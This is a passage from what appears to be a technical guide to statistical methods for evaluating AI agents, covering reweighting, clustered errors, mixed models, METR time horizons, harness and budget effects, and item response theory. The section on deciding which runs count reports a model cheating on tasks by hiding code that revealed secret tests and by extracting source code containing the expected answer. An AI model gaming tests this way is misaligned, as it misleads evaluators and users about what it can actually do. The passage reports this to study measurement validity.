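The estimates for the two new workloads differ by 36 points, many times any of the standard errors. The estimate for the workload of mostly long tasks is the least precise because half of it depends on only 80 tasks. An evaluator who had known about this workload in advance could have reduced the standard error to 0.020 with the same total number of tasks by choosing 59 short, 144 medium and 197 long ones.

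The first row has a standard error of 0.019 rather than 0.024 because the weights are now fixed. The larger figure includes the uncertainty from drawing the tasks at random, since another draw of 400 could contain more long ones. In this example, all the variation in ρ is between strata, so fixing the mixture removes all of τ². Real tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and fixing the mixture doesn't remove that part of τ². If the agent always completed 60% of the medium tasks and never completed the rest, making ten attempts at each task instead of one would not give a more precise estimate of its success on medium tasks in general.

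*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reweighted old results to compare them with new ones after correcting a collection of puzzles called Enigmata. It weighted the recorded accuracy for each family of puzzles by that family's share of the corrected collection, without running the old models again. The paper describes the comparison as approximate because the corrections had changed some puzzles and marking programs as well as the proportions of the families. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used reweighting because its new versions of benchmark questions could include too many easy ones. The process that generated them succeeded more often at some levels of difficulty than at others. The paper grouped the original questions by the average score of several models and gave each group the weight it had in the original benchmark.

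### Checking the assumption behind the weights

Reweighting assumes that the agent's success rate within a stratum is the same in the test and in use. Suppose the long tasks at one company involve old, undocumented software, and the agent completes only 10% of them instead of 20%. If half the company's tasks are long, the agent's true success rate there is 0.41, so the estimate of 0.46 is five points too high. If only one task in twenty is long, the estimate is only half a point too high.

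An evaluator can start to check this with the benchmark results alone. They list features that differ between the benchmark and the company's work, such as programming language or the quality of the instructions, and check whether success rates within each stratum vary with those features. If the agent completes 30% of well-documented long tasks and 5% of undocumented ones, the "long" stratum is too broad, and the evaluator should split it and find a weight for each part.

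This can't reveal a feature that is missing from the benchmark altogether. To find one, the evaluator needs to run the agent on a sample of real tasks from each stratum, using the same configuration and marking rule. Small samples make this a weak check. With 80 long tasks in the benchmark and 50 from the company, the two success rates would have to differ by about 14 points to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. It therefore makes sense to focus most of the checking on strata with large weights.

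The weights may also be wrong. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a team that used a language model to sort a company's internal requests into types of task. The model's labels matched the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the type. When the team sorted a second batch from a different period, no type's share changed by more than three percentage points. For the invented agent, moving three percentage points of weight from short tasks to long ones lowers the estimate by about two points.

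### When a stratum has no tests

If the benchmark contains no tasks from some stratum, the evaluator can still bound the overall success rate. The evaluator gets the lower bound by assuming the agent fails every task in that stratum and the upper bound by assuming it completes them all, so the bounds differ by the stratum's weight.

Suppose the benchmark had left out long tasks. In the workload with 50% long tasks, the other strata contribute 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the success rate lies between 0.36 and 0.86. For the workload with 5% long tasks, the bounds are 0.81 and 0.86, which may be precise enough for the user. Sampling error in the tested strata widens both ranges slightly.

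Dropping the untested stratum and averaging over the rest would give 0.72 for the first workload. This assumes that the agent does as well on long tasks as on the others, but its true rate on the whole workload is 0.46. A more defensible assumption is that long tasks are no easier for the agent than medium ones, which lowers the upper bound from 0.86 to 0.66. Testing even a few long tasks would improve the estimate more. If the evaluator ran ten and the agent completed two, the estimate would be 0.46 with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

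### Items that come in groups

The variance formula assumes that the evaluator drew each task independently. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one code repository. An agent that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

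A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between items in the same cluster. It takes the ordinary variance and adds the product of the two items' deviations from the mean for every pair in the same cluster. When clusters are of equal size m and any two items in a cluster have correlation r, this multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m−1)r. Suppose the invented agent's 400 tasks come from 40 repositories with ten tasks each, and r is 0.1. The variance is then 1.9 times as large, so the 400 tasks give about as much precision as 210 independent ones, and the standard error for generalized accuracy with one attempt per task rises from 0.024 to 0.032.

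Miller measured the effect in 2024 with models from Anthropic. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions in each of ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H, both reading tests with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing from the same year that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

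Software can do the calculation with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and records how much the average varies between them. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that draws whole clusters rather than single items. The same method works for repeated attempts, because the attempts at one task also form a cluster.

Whether clusters matter depends on the target. They don't matter for benchmark accuracy, as long as the attempts are independent, because the evaluator isn't generalizing to other passages or repositories. The same choice of target arises for larger groups of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on the 507 business tasks mentioned earlier, which fall into five scenarios such as retail and banking support. Its average success rate ranged from 46% in consulting services to 64% in retail. If a claim covers only those five scenarios,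 weighted equally, their figures imply an average of 52% with a standard error of 1.5 points. If it covers business work in general, the scenarios are a sample of five units, and the standard error rises to 3.3 points. That standard error is itself uncertain, because five scenarios are too few to estimate reliably how much scenarios vary.

The ordinary formula isn't always badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, takes its 500 issues from only 12 repositories. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used resampling to estimate how much luck inflates the top scores on it. Their corrections were broadly similar whether or not they assumed the issues were independent.

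### Mixed models

A generalized linear mixed model describes all the results with one equation instead of averaging each system's results separately. The simplest version gives every system an ability α and every item a difficulty d:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = α − d

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when ρ is 0.5 and about 1 when ρ is 0.73. The evaluator estimates a separate α for each system but treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually normal with mean zero. The evaluator also estimates the spread of this distribution, so the fitted model describes items outside the benchmark as well as those in it. Military testers treat the days on which they test equipment in the same way. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that this accounts for differences between days and lets the results apply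 beyond the few days of testing.

Generalized accuracy is the average of ρ over the distribution of difficulties, which can differ a lot from ρ at the average difficulty. For example, a system with α = 1 completes an item of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 65% if the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.

The equation can include further random terms for other groupings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes one for each prompt, because every prompt was run several times under different conditions, including with and without web search. A random term for each passage or repository accounts for clustering. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this approach assumes the same correlation within every cluster. The clustered standard error doesn't need that assumption,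 so the paper recommends comparing the two methods on held-out data when the questions on some passages may be much more repetitive than those on others.

### NIST's comparison of methods

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) tested mixed models on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models. The language models were evaluated on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (many kinds of reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

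NIST compared mixed models with two simpler methods. The first treats every question score as a single result and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, works with averages over repeated trials of each question and calculates the standard error differently for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different 95% intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the first method's intervals were much too wide because they included uncertainty about the choice of questions. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest. The regression-free intervals were narrower, and the mixed model's were the narrowest.

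Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST noted. Suppose a second agent scores 0.70 to the invented agent's 0.67, with success rates three points higher at every task length, and both attempt each task ten times. The 95% margin of error on the difference in benchmark accuracy is about 1.7 points, so the second agent is clearly ahead on those 400 tasks. The margin for generalized accuracy, found by combining the two agents' separate standard errors, is about 4.1 points, so the three-point lead could be due to the choice of tasks.

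This second conclusion is too cautious when both systems have attempted the same tasks. A paired analysis calculates the difference between their pass rates on each task, then averages those differences. In the invented case the true difference is three points on every task, so the choice of tasks adds no error and the margin shrinks back to 1.7 points. Pairing can also reduce the error greatly with real systems. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b on 104 booking tasks before and after further training. Its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the samples were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points, but the paired standard error was 1.1.

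Pairing does not reduce the error from random variation between attempts at the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, this error is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. Repeated attempts therefore tend to be more useful for comparing two systems than for estimating one system's generalized accuracy.

Mixed models can also separate the two terms of the variance formula for different parts of a benchmark. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. Success varied more from question to question on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables. It varied more between attempts at the same question on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. By the variance formula, extra attempts per question should therefore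 reduce the variance of an estimate more on Formal Fallacies. Mixed models also estimate the difficulty of each question.

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. In the simple version above, the difficulties must follow the assumed distribution, and a hard item must lower every system's log-odds by the same amount. The second assumption can fail badly. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) fitted mixed models to results on questions about teaching, diet and caregiving. Allowing each system to have its own strengths by field greatly improved the fit, so a single ability per system was a poor summary. NIST says that its results hold when the mixed model is well specified, and that fitting one provides some ways to check this. For example, an evaluator can compare the success rates predicted by the mixed model for each system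 in each field with the observed rates.

### Sharing information between small groups

The bank in the first example had only three long jobs in its own programming language. Treating them as a separate stratum ignores the results from the other languages, but merging all the languages assumes that they don't differ. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a compromise designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It fits mixed models in which attempts belong to items, items to subfields and subfields to fields. It is Bayesian, so the evaluator states a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data.

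Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the average of similar groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. Suppose an agent's success rates in different fields average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and it completes one of five tasks in a new field. A simple pooling formula gives an estimate of 47% for that field. If it instead completes 10 of 50 tasks, the observed rate is still 20%, but the pooled estimate is 27%.

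Partial pooling helps when the evaluator has no reason to expect one group of tasks to be harder than another. It would mislead if the five tasks were long and all the others short, because the formula would pull their low success rate up toward an average that doesn't apply to them. In that case, the evaluator should include length in the equation, so that the estimate moves toward the success rate predicted for long tasks.

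A Bayesian analysis gives a distribution of plausible success rates, which is useful for decisions that depend on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether a developer with a danger threshold of 25% should treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. With the distribution, the developer can calculate the probability that the true rate is above 25%. That probability depends partly on the prior, especially with few results, so an evaluator should repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that these Bayesian models take more skill to fit and check than a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. If every stratum has 80 or more tasks, a weighted average with an appropriate standard error will often be enough.

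## Grouping tasks by difficulty and length

Dividing tasks into short, medium and long ones, as with the invented agent, is a crude way to account for difficulty because it treats the shortest and longest medium tasks alike. Each group's estimate also ignores the results from the other two. Many evaluators instead estimate success as a smooth function of difficulty. Every result contributes to the whole curve, and a user can read off a success rate for tasks of any difficulty, but the evaluator has to assume something about the curve's shape.

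The evaluator also needs a measure of difficulty. A popular choice is the time a skilled person takes, because its units are familiar and it doesn't depend on how AI systems performed. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from models' results, then converts the estimates into human time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely cited curve of this kind comes from METR, a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI usually spends much less time on the task.

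"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" used 170 tasks from three suites. Sixty-six were single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven were machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

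For most of the longer tasks, METR paid professionals to make timed attempts. They averaged about five years of relevant experience but had no prior knowledge of the particular project. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR converted partial scores into success or failure using a threshold based on human performance.

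For each agent, METR fits this curve:

p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 0.5. Each halving of the task's length adds β to the log-odds of success. The equation resembles the simple mixed model described earlier, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated item difficulty.

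METR groups tasks that are variants of one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, into families. Each task from a family of n tasks gets the weight 1/√n in the fit. A family of 16 therefore has a total weight of 4, a compromise between the 16 it would have if every task counted equally and the 1 it would have if every family did. None of these weightings reflects how often people need such tasks done. A user whose work mostly resembles a few families could refit the curve with different weights, since METR publishes its data.

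### Reading one model's curve

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, on this original suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers determine the slope. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.4 halvings. So β is 1.39/3.4, or about 0.4, and each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which makes the slope of the same curve 0.58.)

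| Success probability | Odds of success | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4:1 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9:1 | 7 min |
| 95% | 19:1 | 2 min |
| 99% | 99:1 | 7 seconds |

The last row is an unreliable extrapolation. The only tasks in the suite that take people about seven seconds are single steps such as multiple-choice questions, so the row provides almost no evidence about software work. It also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which the success rate halves each time a task's length increases by a fixed amount of human time. A half-life curve that passes through 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes reaches 99% at about four minutes, more than 30 times as long as the logistic curve's seven seconds.

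The existing data can't show which curve shape is right. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A Weibull survival curve, which includes the half-life curve as a special case, did about as well as the standard logistic curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If errors made 2% of the tasks in every band impossible, no model could exceed 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

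Even the 50% and 80% horizons can mislead, because the curve has only two parameters and results at one end affect its fit at the other. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, by counting all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The change made the fitted curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

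*How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The model completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it completed none of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band. An evaluator should therefore compare a curve with the observed success rate in each band before reading a number off the curve.

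A model with a 50% success rate at its horizon may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if success depended only on length and the attempts were independent. For a recurring task, a few trial runs may therefore predict a model's reliability better than the task's length does.

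### How the horizon changes with the tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
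| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The models were the same in both columns. METR had also switched to different software for running the agents, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 270 minutes when METR ran the original tasks on the new software. The increase in its horizon is therefore probably due to the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

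The change also affected comparisons between models. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the original suite and 59 times on the enlarged one. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide. Even on the enlarged suite, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

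Other choices that METR considered reasonable could have changed the results by more. For recent models, using a different curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few machine learning research tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the large drop simply illustrates how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

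Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged suite have human timings. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data lists the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. With this much noise, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One method that METR tried suggests that correcting for the noise would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but the result is consistent with anything from 0 to 60%.

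METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

### Deciding which runs count

After choosing the tasks, an evaluator still has to decide how to treat runs in which the agent cheated. In METR's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), that decision changed the result more than any of the choices above. METR found that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

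| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates differ most on tasks with the most cheating. If those are also the longest tasks, as they might be when an agent cheats because it is stuck, the scoring choice changes the fitted curve most at long task lengths, where a high horizon is estimated.

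Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, because a program that passes stolen tests may not do the job. Excluding the cheating runs comes closer to measuring how well the agent would do if it never cheated, but it assumes the remaining runs are typical. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left several informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheating runs as successes measures how often the agent can satisfy the marking program by any means, which might interest someone studying security.

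METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a published time horizon should include the prompts and the rule for handling runs in which the model cheated.

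### Equal human time, unequal reliability

Grouping tasks by length works only if length predicts success. It does across METR's software suite as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it mostly doesn't for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. They refitted METR's data, replacing log₂ t with a flexible function of task length t, estimated from the data and shared by all models. This function was nearly flat in that range, so a half-hour task was barely harder for AI systems than a three-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

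On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, the more flexible curves predicted results on left-out tasks better than METR's straight-line version with a shared slope. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincided, so the finding barely changes their 50% horizons. The finding matters more to a user who wants to divide a workload by length. Separating ten-minute tasks from twenty-minute ones would mostly shrink the samples without separating easy tasks from hard ones.

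The differences between fields are larger. When METR applied its method elsewhere, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for visual computer use. In some fields, the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding and a broad range of labor-market tasks as examples. An evaluator can still calculate a horizon in such a field, but it is a poor predictor of which tasks the system will complete.

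How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared METR's own staff with outside contractors on a few real repairs to METR's software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a success rate of 91% on a 5-minute task and 68% on an 81-minute task. The 2024 models that METR tried on these repairs succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A company that looks up its own staff's times on METR's curve is therefore likely to overestimate how often a model will succeed.

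METR also rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" work, such as limited resources, novelty, or surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, although performance on messier and less messy tasks improved at similar rates. All of METR's tasks are tidier than much real work, since a program can score them and few penalize a single mistake. A curve fitted to them will probably overestimate how well agents do on a user's messier tasks, even those of the same length.

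*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of length and field together. Its benchmark has 396 tasks, with 33 for each combination of four lengths and three fields (software engineering, web research and document processing). Ten open-source models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. Each task has three to six weighted subtasks, and the main score gives partial credit by adding up the weights of those the agent completes.

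| Field | Tasks of up to 5 minutes | Tasks of 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Agents did better at software than at documents on the shortest tasks, but much worse on the longest. With equal numbers of tasks from the two fields, the combined score falls from 0.82 on the shortest tasks to about 0.58 on the longest, a decline that matches neither field's own. By Salmon's test, length is relevant to dividing software tasks but nearly irrelevant to dividing document tasks.

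An agent that completes most of a task but never finishes it still gets most of the credit, so these scores aren't success rates. The lengths are estimates, and the researchers checked them against their own times on only a sample of tasks. A document task may take a person hours because there is a lot to read, while an agent needs only a few steps. Khanal and colleagues therefore recorded each task's expected number of tool calls separately from human time, and found in a pilot study that the two could differ considerably.

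They also compared how much success rates varied from one task to another. For the strongest models, the variance among long tasks was at least 2.37 times the variance among short ones, compared with at most 1.26 times for middling models. This is probably because strong models complete some long tasks and fail others, whereas weaker models fail nearly all of them. For strong models, τ² in the variance formula given earlier is therefore larger for long tasks, so an evaluator needs more long tasks than short ones to reach the same precision.

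### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

An evaluator can rate each task on several demand scales as well as length, with each scale measuring how much of one ability the task requires. The scales might cover visual perception, specialist knowledge, or the amount of information to keep track of. METR's messiness ratings are a limited version of this, and they helped predict success even after accounting for length.

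Suppose a benchmark contains 60 tasks that each take a person half an hour. An agent completes 36 of the 40 that require little visual perception but only 5 of the 20 that require a lot. Its average success rate is 68%. At a company where 70% of half-hour tasks are highly visual, the two groups' rates of 90% and 25% give an estimate of about 45%. A curve based only on length would give both groups the same estimate, because all 60 tasks take the same time.

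With graded scales, the evaluator can fit a success curve for each ability and find the level of demand at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. Together, these levels form a profile of the agent instead of a single horizon. To predict success on a new task, the evaluator rates the task's demands and compares them with the profile.

The scales are hard to combine. The simplest equation subtracts a penalty for each demand from the log-odds of success, which implies that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. But legal knowledge doesn't help an agent that can't read the scanned contract. The evaluator could instead base the prediction on whichever demand most exceeds the agent's level, but this ignores how several moderate demands can add up. Evaluators rarely have enough data to avoid such assumptions. Seven scales with six levels each have 279,936 possible combinations,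 far more than the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite.

Ratings also depend on judgment, so two people or two language models may rate the same task differently. Raters should use written definitions and not see which tasks the agent failed, since they may otherwise rate those tasks as more demanding. To check whether the scales are worth the effort, the evaluator can leave all tasks from one field out of the fit, predict the agent's results on them from the ratings, and see whether these predictions are more accurate than those based on human completion time alone.

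## Choosing which models a result is compared with

A score of 60% looks good if every other system scores 20% and poor if the others all score 90%. Evaluators also use other systems' results to judge how hard the items are. The systems used for either purpose make up the model population. Before choosing a population, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a single system, because the same model can get very different scores in different configurations.

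### What counts as the system tested

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent must learn the rules and the goal by playing. Scores measure how efficiently a system plays compared with people, rather than simply how often it succeeds. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the Standard harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

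| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both run at max effort and 45 when both run at high. Changing the effort setting moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Because the harness's effect depends on the effort setting, adding a fixed number of points can't correct for it.

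Mixing harnesses can badly distort a comparison between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. When both models use that harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55.

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra's release. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, and the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings that its products use. It benefits from the higher scores, but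 a customer who will use those settings should still prefer a test that includes them.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and now reports both results. A shared interface removes one difference between models, but it may still suit some better than others, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more than one trained to write good notes.

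The computing budget is also part of the configuration. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with a typical limit of 64,000. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate how much models have improved.

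Suppose an old model scores 40% with a small budget and 44% with a large one, while a new model scores 45% and 65%. The new model leads by 5 points on the small budget and by 21 on the large one. Comparing the new model's large-budget score with the old model's published small-budget score would give a lead of 25 points, which is wrong for either budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting a curve instead of one score.

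Models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one of the two conditions, the software reported to the model whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first success. A score from that condition is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. It is useful for estimating what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, but it would overstate the reliability of the insurer's assistant, which gets one chance to answer a customer.

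### Ranking models and ranking systems

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes every evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. On agent benchmarks a row usually stands for a model and scaffold together, so an ability estimated from that row partly reflects the scaffold. The word "model" also needs a definition. Hardy and colleagues, for example, treat GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as two different models.

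In their leaderboard study, rankings of model–scaffold pairs were much more consistent than rankings of models. The formula they use for ranking models on a single benchmark explains why more tasks don't close the gap:

consistency = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(t·s))

V_M is the variance in how good the models are on average. V_MT is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and V_MS is the same for scaffolds. V_E is the remaining noise, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except V_MS/s. If V_MS equals V_M and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, consistency can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. Using four scaffolds raises the limit to 0.8.

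In the real data, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the consistency of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, consistency would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

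Score consistency also depends on which models are ranked. Suppose the error terms in the formula add up to 0.25. If the leaderboard ranges from weak models to the best ones, V_M might be 1, which gives a consistency of 0.8. If only the strongest few models are kept, V_M might fall to 0.1 and consistency to 0.29, even though the tasks and scaffolds are the same. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise estimating consistency again whenever the set of models changes.

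### Item response models

Other models can affect the estimate for one model even when nobody is ranking them. This happens whenever an evaluator uses their results to estimate how hard the items are. The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The probability that a system completes an item is

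P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is a slope that determines how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones. The function σ is the one in METR's curve, so a system has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The simple mixed model described earlier is the special case in which every slope is 1.

Suppose earlier models have attempted a benchmark with equal numbers of items at difficulties 0, 1, 2 and 3, all with a slope of 1. A new model attempts only items of difficulty 2 and completes half of them, so its estimated ability is 2. The formula gives it success rates of 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% at the four difficulties, or about 60% on the whole benchmark. The raw score of 50% is too low because the new model attempted harder items than average.

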